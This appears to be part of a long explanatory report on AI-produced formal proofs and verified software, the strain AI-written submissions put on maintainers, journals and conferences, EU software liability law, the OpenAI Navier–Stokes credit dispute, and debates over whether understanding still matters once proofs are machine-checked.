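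The main obstacle to proving software correct used to be the amount of work. seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), has 8,700 lines of C, about as many as a typical app in Deng and colleagues' audit. Its proof took 20 person-years and is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

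In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal proofs of software, had Claude write proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that such proofs are now practical for software that could never have justified years of expert effort. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs to see whether they crash (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

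Fuzz tests were a convenient starting point because each one already implies a specification, that the program shouldn't crash. Claude turned "doesn't crash on the inputs we tried" into "doesn't crash on any input under 64 megabytes" and tried to prove it. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so they can't all be tested. When a proof failed because the library had a bug, Claude could fix the bug and try again. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that this found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

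These proofs are valuable but narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they establish that 239 test programs, each of which uses some part of a library, finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't cover inputs above a certain size or parts of a library that no test program uses. They also don't establish that the answers are right, so a calendar library that put every date in the wrong year could pass.

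The proofs are about compiled code for RISC-V, a type of processor that few desktop computers use, and they rely on a mathematical model of Linux. If real Linux behaves differently from the model, the guarantee may not hold. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that working with compiled code has a big advantage, because nobody has to trust the compiler. Leip's team has produced a similar proof for one program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers, which is harder to model.

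Claude also proved that one piece of software, the zlib compression code in Linux, follows the published standard for the format, which is a stronger result than proving that it doesn't crash. seL4's proof is also of this stronger kind, because it shows that the program does what its specification requires. The 20 person-years it took therefore aren't a fair measure of the work people would have needed for the 123 no-crash proofs.

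Other projects prove things about a description of a program instead of the program itself. In 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, had a model describe one of Anthropic's software packages in Lean, which led to 16 bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but argue that this doesn't settle whether the code is correct. If the AI left something out of its description, the proof can be correct and the program still wrong. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but their reasoning is sound. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about these methods but doesn't feel much more confident on hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for so many different things.

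### What a person still has to read

Somebody has to read the theorem's formal statement, any definitions that experts haven't already vetted, and the list of axioms. Even a proof of 17 million lines doesn't add to this reading. Mathlib reduces it further by supplying definitions, which Hales counts at more than 100,000 from over 700 contributors, but recent research often needs definitions that Mathlib doesn't have.

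People can also test a definition instead of only reading it. *The Twenty Lines* does this by removing clauses from the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and proving in Lean what goes wrong. Someone worried about the sporadic groups in Tau Ceti could ask an AI to prove in Lean that the library's version of the smallest one has 7,920 elements, as it should. A wrong definition might still pass, since different groups can be the same size, but proving a few dozen facts like this would leave far less room for error than quickly reading 5,600 lines.

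For a program, somebody has to read the specification and know what the proof assumes about the computer it runs on. Specifications are often harder to get right than theorems. The dog groomer with the leaking booking app might ask for a proof that the app sends each user only their own bookings. An app that showed everyone an empty page would satisfy that, so the groomer would also have to require that customers see all their own bookings. These rules would lock the groomer out of customers' bookings, so the specification needs an exception for the owner. If the groomer later hires an assistant who may see appointments but not phone numbers, the old proof will still be valid, but its specification won't include that restriction.

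## Who does the checking, and who answers for the result?

Someone who submits AI-written work without examining it leaves the checking to whoever receives it, often a volunteer. Software projects and mathematicians have responded by limiting what people may submit and making submitters answerable for it. European law similarly makes people who sell software answerable for it. Someone who never understood a program or proof can still withdraw it or pay for the damage its faults cause, but they can't explain it, and an explanation is much of what readers want from mathematics.

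### Reports that take minutes to write

curl is a free program for moving data over the internet, and a huge number of devices contain it. From April 2019 its maintainers paid people who found security holes in it. The scheme turned up 87 real vulnerabilities and paid out a little over $100,000. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, closed it at the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he wrote that more than 15% of reports used to be right, but that in 2025 fewer than 5% were. The maintainers had once read fewer than seven reports for each real hole, and now they were reading more than twenty.

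People had a financial reason to keep sending AI-written security reports to curl. Suppose a valid report earns $500, a model can write one in five minutes, and 2% of such reports are valid. Each report then earns its sender $10 on average. If the maintainers need an hour to assess each one, they spend an average of 50 hours for every real vulnerability. Senders could save them most of that time by checking the reports first, but they would have to learn how curl works to do it.

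Removing the reward eliminates the $10. By April 2026, Stenberg said that most of the nonsense reports had stopped, but he was spending hours a day on reports that were often good. Better models hadn't freed up his time, because someone who knows the code still has to confirm a correct report and decide how to fix the fault.

In February 2026 GitHub gave maintainers two new settings for pull requests. One turns pull requests off, and the other limits them to collaborators, people the maintainers have already given access. Both settings save time because maintainers no longer look at what strangers send, but they also turn away a stranger with a good first fix. The company that doubled its output handled the extra code by merging about a third of it without human review. Maintainers can't safely do that with code from contributors they have never met.

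### More users and less income

Maintainers may also lose the kind of attention they want. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (January 2026), the economists Koren, Békés and colleagues model what happens when agents choose and assemble free software for people. In the model, users can work with a package directly or through an agent. Direct users read the documentation, report bugs and sometimes pay for something, while people who use an agent may never learn the package's name. Projects vary in quality, and developers publish one only if they expect enough in return.

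In this model, AI makes software cheaper to build, which increases demand for packages, but it also cuts what maintainers earn per user. Suppose a maintainer needs £1,500 a year to continue and earns £2 from each direct user. With 1,000 direct users, she earns £2,000. If AI doubles her users to 2,000 but 1,400 of them come through agents, she earns £1,200 from the other 600 and stops. Koren and colleagues find that when direct use is the only source of income, widespread vibe coding reduces the number and quality of packages and leaves people worse off, even though they are more productive.

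That result depends heavily on the assumption about income. If each agent user in the example brought in 50p, the maintainer would earn £1,900 and carry on. The model also fits less well for the many maintainers who are paid by a company that needs the package, or who work on it for pleasure.

It is a better fit for Tailwind, a free toolkit for styling web pages. The company behind Tailwind sold extra products to people who came to read the documentation. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, said Tailwind was more popular than ever, but that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%. He had just laid off three of his four engineers. Lost visits may not explain all of the fall in revenue, because a model can also build the kind of ready-made page components that Tailwind sold.

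### Preprints, conferences and jobs

Journal editors are receiving more AI-written proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the publishing committee of the International Mathematical Union, told the magazine that AI can be extremely useful but this benefit was getting small "compared to the huge mess around it".

Most mathematicians, and many other scientists, post their work on the arXiv server before peer review. Its moderators screen papers but don't referee them. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, and called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), mentions a growing number of "thin papers of narrow scope".

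Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, which Times Higher Education reported as a record. That was about 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with about 3% expected at the earlier pace of growth. A single month can't show whether the cap caused the slowdown, and the figures cover every subject and include papers written without AI. The cap also affects only people who would have posted more than two papers, so it does little to limit growth that comes from more people submitting.

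STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has gone further with experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee thinks AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, according to *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions each, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, reviewers will have to write almost 5,000 instead of about 2,400.

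Publicly named authors risk their reputations if a paper turns out to be nonsense. The video makes one of them spend some time on the paper before asking reviewers to spend days on it. But an author can read out a script that a model wrote, so a video is weaker evidence of understanding than a conversation with unexpected questions.

Hiring committees can ask candidates to explain their work. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. A candidate would then gain nothing from a fourth paper from that period, and the committee would have time to discuss the three.

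Committees used to treat publication in a prestigious journal as a sign of a good paper, and good papers as a sign of a good mathematician, as Baker (2026) points out in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. He agrees with what he sees as an emerging consensus that journals should judge the mathematics and not how much of it came from AI. But then a publication no longer shows what its author can do, so some other committee has to test that.

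Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October 2026 to discuss this and related questions. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving less weight to proving something first, especially if AI tools can produce the argument with little work. It also recommends more credit for good questions, for formalisation, and for turning a verified AI proof of an important result into something people can read. Applicants might submit explanatory videos or examples of their writing for different audiences. The participants admit that these changes may mean more work for departments, at least for a while.

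### Who may submit AI-written code

Open-source projects have mostly chosen between two kinds of rule. Under one kind, used by the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, AI-written code is accepted if a person takes responsibility for it. Each change carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which someone certifies that they have the right to submit it. An AI agent may not add this line. The person who adds it must review the code and check its licence, and they name the AI tool on a separate "Assisted-by" line. Under the kernel's guidelines, people should not submit changes they can't understand and defend.

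LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, has a similar policy. Contributors must read whatever a model wrote before asking anyone else to read it, and must be able to answer questions about it. A contribution should also be worth more to the project than the time needed to review it. A beginner's first patch often isn't, but maintainers used to review such patches anyway because some beginners become maintainers. They have less reason to do so if the beginner only passes review comments to a model.

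Other projects ban or restrict AI-written code. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned it in 2024, and NetBSD, another operating system, began requiring written approval in advance the same year. QEMU, a program that imitates one computer on another, banned it in 2025, mainly because its developers thought contributors couldn't honestly certify where the code came from while its copyright status was unsettled. Someone who has read and understood every line of AI-written code could submit it to the Linux kernel but not to QEMU.

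Maintainers can't watch people work, so both kinds of rule depend on honesty. Timothy Chow's objection to Riehl's proposal applies to bans, which give people a reason to hide their use of AI and are most likely to drive away the honest ones. Under the kernel's approach, a maintainer can at least ask why a line is there, although the contributor may paste in a model's answer. A ban saves an overloaded project time because a maintainer can close an obviously AI-written patch at once. Under the kernel's approach, they must read enough of the patch to find out that the sender doesn't understand it.

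### Defective software

None of these rules helps a customer harmed by a faulty program, but in the European Union that customer may soon have a stronger claim. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but needn't show that anyone was careless. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

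Suppose someone vibe codes an app that calculates insulin doses and sells it, and a wrong dose puts a customer in hospital. Not having read the code is no defence. The seller can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that test is objective, so the seller's own ignorance doesn't count. A court can also order the seller to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the app was defective if the seller doesn't.

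The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover a breach of privacy on its own, so it wouldn't help customers of the dog groomer whose booking app leaked their addresses. They would have to use data protection law, which makes the groomer responsible for the data because she decided to collect it. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so someone who gives away a weekend project usually isn't liable under it.

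A second 2024 law, the Cyber Resilience Act, deals with security before anything goes wrong. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security holes that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also assess a product's risks, sell it without known exploitable holes, keep technical documentation and supply security updates. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that sells vibe-coded software will therefore need a person or process that can find and repair a hole in code nobody has read. The Act mostly covers products that people sell, so the groomer's own booking page would probably fall outside it.

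The European Commission also proposed a directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI when liability depends on fault, but abandoned it in 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case.

People who must pay for a fault in AI-written code will find it hard to recover the money from the company whose model wrote it. In its December 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe, OpenAI tells users to check output for accuracy before relying on it, and limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is more. Someone on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240. Large AI companies protect business customers against some copyright claims, but that protection doesn't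 cover bugs. Lovable likewise left its customers responsible for its leaking apps.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a company can't use its contract terms to avoid liability to an injured person. The maker of a defective component may be liable along with the maker of the whole product. But the Directive doesn't settle whether a company whose model wrote some of a product's code has supplied a component, so courts will probably have to decide.

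One argument for leaving most of this risk with the user is that the user, unlike the AI company, can know whether a function will end up in a game or an insulin calculator. But a beginner can't judge the code, and the company could reduce some common faults for everybody. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, for example, standard security instructions more than halved the number of flaws that came back.

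### Answering for work one can't explain

Product liability shows that people can be held responsible for things they don't understand. A restaurant owner who can't cook is still responsible for food poisoning, because the owner profits from the restaurant and decides whom to hire and how much to spend on hygiene. Someone who sells a vibe-coded app is in the same position. Knowing they may have to pay for faults gives them a reason to buy testing or hire a reviewer, even if they never learn to program.

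Mathematicians have a version of this rule. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello et al., 2026) states that responsibility for correctness and for citations "remains exclusively with the human authors", whatever tools they used. More than 2,600 people have signed the declaration, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. On this view, a person who posts a proof without reading it deserves the blame if it is wrong.

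The opposite answer is that blame isn't enough. A penalty has little effect on someone with nothing to lose, such as a stranger who sends curl a report from a new account. More importantly, answering for work also means answering questions about it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by AGMAI, an independent advisory group of nine prominent mathematicians, describes the traditional norm that authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. According to the paper, when the work is important, they also regularly give talks and respond to colleagues. Of these duties, someone who can't explain a proof can only take responsibility for it, and can't do that very well.

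When checking exposed a gap in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he and Taylor could repair it because they knew what the faulty part was for. An author who had never understood the proof could ask a model for a repair, but would then have a second argument they couldn't judge. If Lean accepted the new version, they would know the theorem was true, but they still couldn't tell a colleague whether the same method might work elsewhere.

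Both answers are right, but about different duties. The groomer's customers want the leak closed, which the groomer can pay a programmer to do, and perhaps some compensation. A referee with a question about page 12 wants an explanation, and accepting the blame doesn't provide one. Mathematicians can therefore reasonably expect more of authors than the law requires of people who sell apps. Harvard CMSA suggests that large teams list who did what, as laboratory scientists do. Where roles aren't clear, it says, the authors should collectively understand the paper "at a granular level", and neither formal nor AI checking replaces that responsibility. Asking only for collective understanding is sensible, because a very large project may have no single author who understands all of it.

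### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the speed of a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, with a formal version in Lean. The question was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize, which OpenAI doesn't intend to claim.

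An unreleased model found the proof. *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and producing some 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 700 years to read them all.

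Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working privately on closely related equations for about a year. They used Claude, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and other models, and built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says that they had their main results on 15 August and that Lean verified the first AI-generated proof on 22 August. They then began turning the model's difficult arguments into readable papers.

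OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and had its proof on 5 September. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt, and eventually learned that it was after information about his and Alpöge's work had reached the company. He says he also asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and got no answer.

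OpenAI has since said that it did not access the two men's data while working on the proof. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also said it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the men's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the two approaches appeared to be different. If they were, that is evidence against direct copying, but the rumours or the drafts may still have helped in some less obvious way. An honest human collaborator can usually say where an idea came from, but even the company that trained a model may be unable to find out where the model's idea came from.

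The argument over authorship concerned Alpöge's employer. In Willison's summary of Buckmaster's account, OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write the paper about its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. The Pioneer reports that the people involved give different accounts of these private conversations. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations about the proof's origins.

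If Buckmaster's account is right, OpenAI treated authorship as something it could offer one mathematician and withhold from another for commercial reasons. Under the usual rule, authors are the people who did the work and can answer for it. Here agents had found the argument, so nobody could straightforwardly claim to have discovered it, but Buckmaster and Alpöge were both unusually well placed to explain it.

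The order of events also creates a bad incentive. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a verified proof and took time to make it readable. Within about two weeks, OpenAI, which had far more computing power, had proved a more famous theorem, and the pair rushed to publish their own results shortly before OpenAI announced its proof. Although OpenAI hadn't proved the same theorems, another pair in their position might reasonably decide to post the Lean code first and work out what it means later.

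### What the laboratories owe

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement about a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and their field. According to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, they see solving problems as a means to human understanding and believe that mass-producing proofs endangers that understanding. Terence Tao signed the statement, though he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

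The medallists' practical complaint was about haste. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, some companies had announced AI solutions without leaving time to write them up properly, work out which ideas were new, or cite the people whose work they used. The medallists thought this raised serious problems of attribution and plagiarism. Alper and colleagues had already objected, in the Leiden Declaration that June, to results that appear in a press release or blog post before anyone can evaluate them.

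OpenAI then had a much larger release to plan. On 21 September, it disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, and they set up the advisory group, AGMAI, instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stresses that its members receive no money from OpenAI and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. AGMAI can only advise, and responsibility for each decision stays with the company that makes it.

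The group asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies, and published its recommendations on 29 September. Under these, a mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it in the usual way and give talks about it. If nobody fully understands it, the laboratory should search the literature for related ideas, have a model rewrite the proof in a normal style, and help people to understand it. AGMAI doesn't accept the limits of current models as an excuse for a careless write-up.

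OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) gives enough detail to compare the release with several of the recommendations.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Used an unreleased model, and said it was working to release it responsibly |
| Deposit papers where no AI company controls them | Used its own public GitHub repository, and promised to keep every earlier version |
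| Give the prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | Gave an average computing cost, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Included Lean versions of many proofs but not all |
| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said it had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Support human understanding, with independent non-profits distributing the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

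This is a fair amount of compliance for one week, and disclosing the number of problems attempted partly addresses Tao's complaint about unreported failures. But with only ten summaries for 372 families of results, most of the work of explaining the proofs falls to mathematicians, who hadn't asked for it. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, so the company probably spent less time requesting many of them than an expert will need to read their introductions.

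OpenAI replied to such criticism on 26 October, when it announced three more results, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand each result, and had followed their advice on how to release it. The experts recommended a different approach for each result.

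Calling a proof raw data implies that it should be reported like data. A biologist who publishes measurements doesn't have to explain them all, and other people may explain them better, but she does have to say how she collected them. Ideally, someone else can repeat the experiment. For a proof, this would mean reporting the model, the prompts and the failures, which is close to AGMAI's list. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat an experiment that used an unreleased model. The company also introduced the same manuscripts as "new discoveries", and people who announce a discovery usually expect to answer questions about it.

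Not all mathematicians want laboratories to do the explaining. AGMAI wants significant results released as soon as possible, even if nobody understands them yet, and thinks the work of understanding them should be "organic and community led". It asks the companies to pay for that work without directing it. OpenAI's shepherds partly fit this approach, since mathematicians organise the groups and advised on the releases. But OpenAI chose whom to ask, while AGMAI recommends that an independent institution decide which groups to fund.

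## Does understanding still matter when the result can be checked?

Understanding still matters to people who want to extend a result, change a program or decide what to ask for next, though AI models are taking over some of that work. Whether people should also want understanding for its own sake depends on their values, not on whether the result can be checked. The best test case so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians knew it was correct before any of them could read it.

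### Correctness as the goal

Thomas Hales, who values mathematics for its reliability, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after about four years the referees said they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't check all of it. Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014. Someone who wants reliability would prefer a formal proof that nobody has read to a readable one that may be wrong.

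Reliable theorems are useful because other people can build on them without going through the proofs. In 1853 the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev compared primes that are one less than a multiple of 4, such as 3, 7 and 11, with primes that are one more, such as 5, 13 and 17. He conjectured that the first kind outweighs the second if larger primes count for less. Hardy, Littlewood and Landau later showed that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for one of the Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge and Claude's proof covers all of those functions, so it implies that Chebyshev's conjecture is true.

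*On the Fujii conjectures* (Neroli, 2026) uses the same case of the hypothesis to disprove one conjecture about weighted primes and prove another. The argument only needs that case to be true, and would be the same whether its proof took two pages or 17 million lines. Most people treat software similarly. Someone who pays a bill online wants the right amount to leave their account, and doesn't care whether a programmer could explain how it happened.

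However, a guarantee of correctness is worth much less when people were already sure of a result, as they were of Fermat's Last Theorem and Viazovska's sphere-packing results. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues that formal proofs of these theorems are valuable only if they do more than confirm them. It accepts that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was different. Mathematicians could hardly follow the prose version, so most of their confidence in the answer came from the Lean version.

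The Riemann hypothesis is an intermediate case. Most number theorists already believed it, but nobody had proved it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson noted that OpenAI's October proof, which ruled out zeros far from the critical line, already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have (Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). If only reliable consequences mattered, the far more famous full proof in November would have added fairly little.

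### Understanding as the product

David Bessis, who left research mathematics to found a machine-learning company, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematicians give too much credit for proving theorems and too little for finding the right definitions. His example is a theorem from a preprint he never submitted. Once he had found the right definitions, the proof took only a few pages. The definitions were the real advance, and they later appeared in a 700-page book. But he became known for another paper, in which he used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture. He calls the Bessis who proved the theorem a "social parasite" on the one who wrote the definitions.

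This system worked because a mathematician could rarely settle a famous conjecture without a new idea, so a hard theorem was good evidence of one. A model can now prove a hard theorem when nobody has had the idea, or at least when nobody can say what it is. Bessis argues that such a proof, even if correct, gives mathematicians nothing to build on. He expects formal mathematics to split into two libraries, one readable and one he calls "Mathslop", whose results people can rely on but have never understood.

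Andrew Ng, a doctoral student at Bonn (not the well-known AI entrepreneur), draws a similar conclusion from Thurston's essay. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (2026), he wants to redefine a mathematician as someone who studies how people understand mathematics, and to change how mathematicians earn credit. Ng opposes the use of language models because of their environmental impact and the conduct of the companies that make them, but sets both objections aside for the sake of argument. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, has a more specific proposal in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He wants universities to credit new and compelling "motivated explanations" much as they have credited proofs of open problems.

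De Toffoli and Duede add a philosophical reason. With an ordinary proof, a person can in principle see that the theorem is true without taking anyone's word for it. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because checkers accepted a 17-million-line proof has to trust the checkers. This is a real difference, although most people who cite an ordinary theorem also trust that someone else has read the proof.

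Thurston argued for the value of understanding in 1994, when computers were no threat to him. Mathematicians therefore didn't invent the argument in response to machines that beat them at proofs, though Bessis admits that it sounds like a convenient excuse.

Idrissi has a better objection. He agrees with most of Bessis's argument but won't treat every theorem as a stand-in for something else, because knowing that a statement is true can be very valuable by itself. If an AI settled a question in his field that had bothered him for years, he would want to know the answer at once, but he wouldn't consider the work finished until he understood why it was true.

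Bessis makes a similar concession for applied mathematics. He thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations for containing plasma if that led to fusion power sooner, even if nobody understood the solution for a century or two. He wouldn't say the same about the Riemann hypothesis.

He also compares mathematics to exercise, since people still go to the gym even though robots are far stronger. This is a good reason to learn mathematics but a weaker reason to understand each new theorem, because people could get the same exercise from existing mathematics.

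### Understanding as a tool

Someone who only wants correct results may still need to understand them to get the next one. Avigad and his co-authors, seven experts in formal proof, think a formal library isn't worth much if nobody uses it. Their main example is Math Inc's AI-written formalisation of Viazovska's results. The team already working on the 8-dimensional result carried on and tried to clean up the AI's code, but soon found it easier to throw it away and start again, still with plenty of help from AI. Naur advised programmers to do the same with code whose authors had gone.

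Correct code can be useless to the next person. Suppose a long proof contains a lemma about 8-dimensional space that is true in every dimension. Someone who needs it in dimension 11 must find it among 200,000 lines, notice that it doesn't depend on the dimension, and restate and reprove it. Bessis quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who calls this work "canonization". It includes generalizing a one-off proof and fitting it into the rest of a library, and it can change the definitions and sometimes the theorem.

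People also need to know the subject to judge a formal statement. The statements about Dirichlet L-functions in Alpöge's release consider only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. Artificial Wasteland shows that some of these functions have a column of zeros with real part 0, so replacing "greater than 0" with "at least 0" would have made the general statement false. Only someone who knew these functions would be likely to notice the error.

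Mathematicians have built quickly on AI results they could read. In August 2026, Alpöge and R. Furman showed that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros are simple and lie on the critical line. A zero is simple if it counts once, like the zero of x at 0, rather than twice, like the zero of x². Avigad and colleagues list this result among those the AI laboratories did well. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and a slightly better figure by Knausgård from October.

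The Riemann hypothesis then put all these zeros on the line, which superseded half of the August theorem. But it doesn't establish that the zeros are simple, so people who understand the August methods may still find them useful. One well-written result that others followed up doesn't prove that the writing made the difference, because the result may also have been easier to improve.

This argument for understanding depends on what AI can't do yet, which is its main weakness. Earlier in 2026, Bessis put the models' ability to do canonization at barely above zero. If they become good at it, a mathematician could ask for the 11-dimensional lemma and get it without learning how the library is organised. Avigad and colleagues also have a stake in carefully built libraries, since several of them have spent years working on one. The argument has stronger evidence than their opinion, though, because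 the sphere-packing team chose to discard free, correct code.

### Understanding later

Perhaps people can check a result now and understand it later with AI's help. Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are too hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages that Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, sent him that night. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

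So she asked a model, Astra, what one component of the proof should guarantee, and it pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the paper. She could soon explain that the central idea was a strange new code with a recursive construction, though she still suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist. Astra saved her a lot of searching, but most people wouldn't have known what to ask.

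OpenAI's October result about the zeta function is a more complete case. Thirteen days after its release, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

Checking a proof first can make it easier to study. Someone who gets stuck on an unchecked argument doesn't know whether they have misunderstood a step or the step is false. If Lean has accepted the step, they can keep trying to understand it without worrying that it is false.

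Once someone has claimed a result, others may not bother with the slower work that remains. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem at the bottom of the last slide of a talk, hoping a younger mathematician would work out the details. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's reason to do so. After Math Inc's announcement, the formalisation expert Patrick Massot warned that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland". The sphere-packing team nevertheless carried on, so being beaten to a result doesn't always stop people from doing the slower work.

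Terence Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a lecture in which he described the last stage of digesting a result as giving it "its right proof rather than its first proof". Even if the incentives improve, mathematicians may not keep up with new results. Aaronson expects them to need years to reconstruct the ideas in the Riemann proof, and asks how many more such results will arrive in the meantime.

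### The Riemann proof after two weeks

Alpöge released his proof only as Lean code, and there was probably more of it than people had ever written (Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). He had said that a version in ordinary language would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real one was about 60,000. Alpöge wrote, "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway", and guessed that most of the argument was unnecessary. Buzzard said at that point that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", which McBurnett also quotes.

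Alpöge was right about the length. Sernau's compact version, which he and colleagues at Anthropic produced with Claude within five days, has less than half a percent as many lines as the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all his checks the next day. There is also a "readable" version of about 300,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, reading the original full-time would take about 24 years, the readable version five months and the compact one five weeks. Anyone hoping to learn from the proof would probably do better with the readable version, because a shorter proof can be harder to follow.

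Other people drew maps of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and finds one hard step, followed by two that mathematicians already understood well:

1. The hard step shows that certain weighted counts of primes never rise far above their expected values throughout some very long ranges. Each range runs from a number Y to Y to the power 1.5, as from a million to a billion.
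2. A zero to the right of the critical line would push such a count too high somewhere in one of these ranges, so there are no zeros there.
3. The zeros that the hypothesis concerns come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

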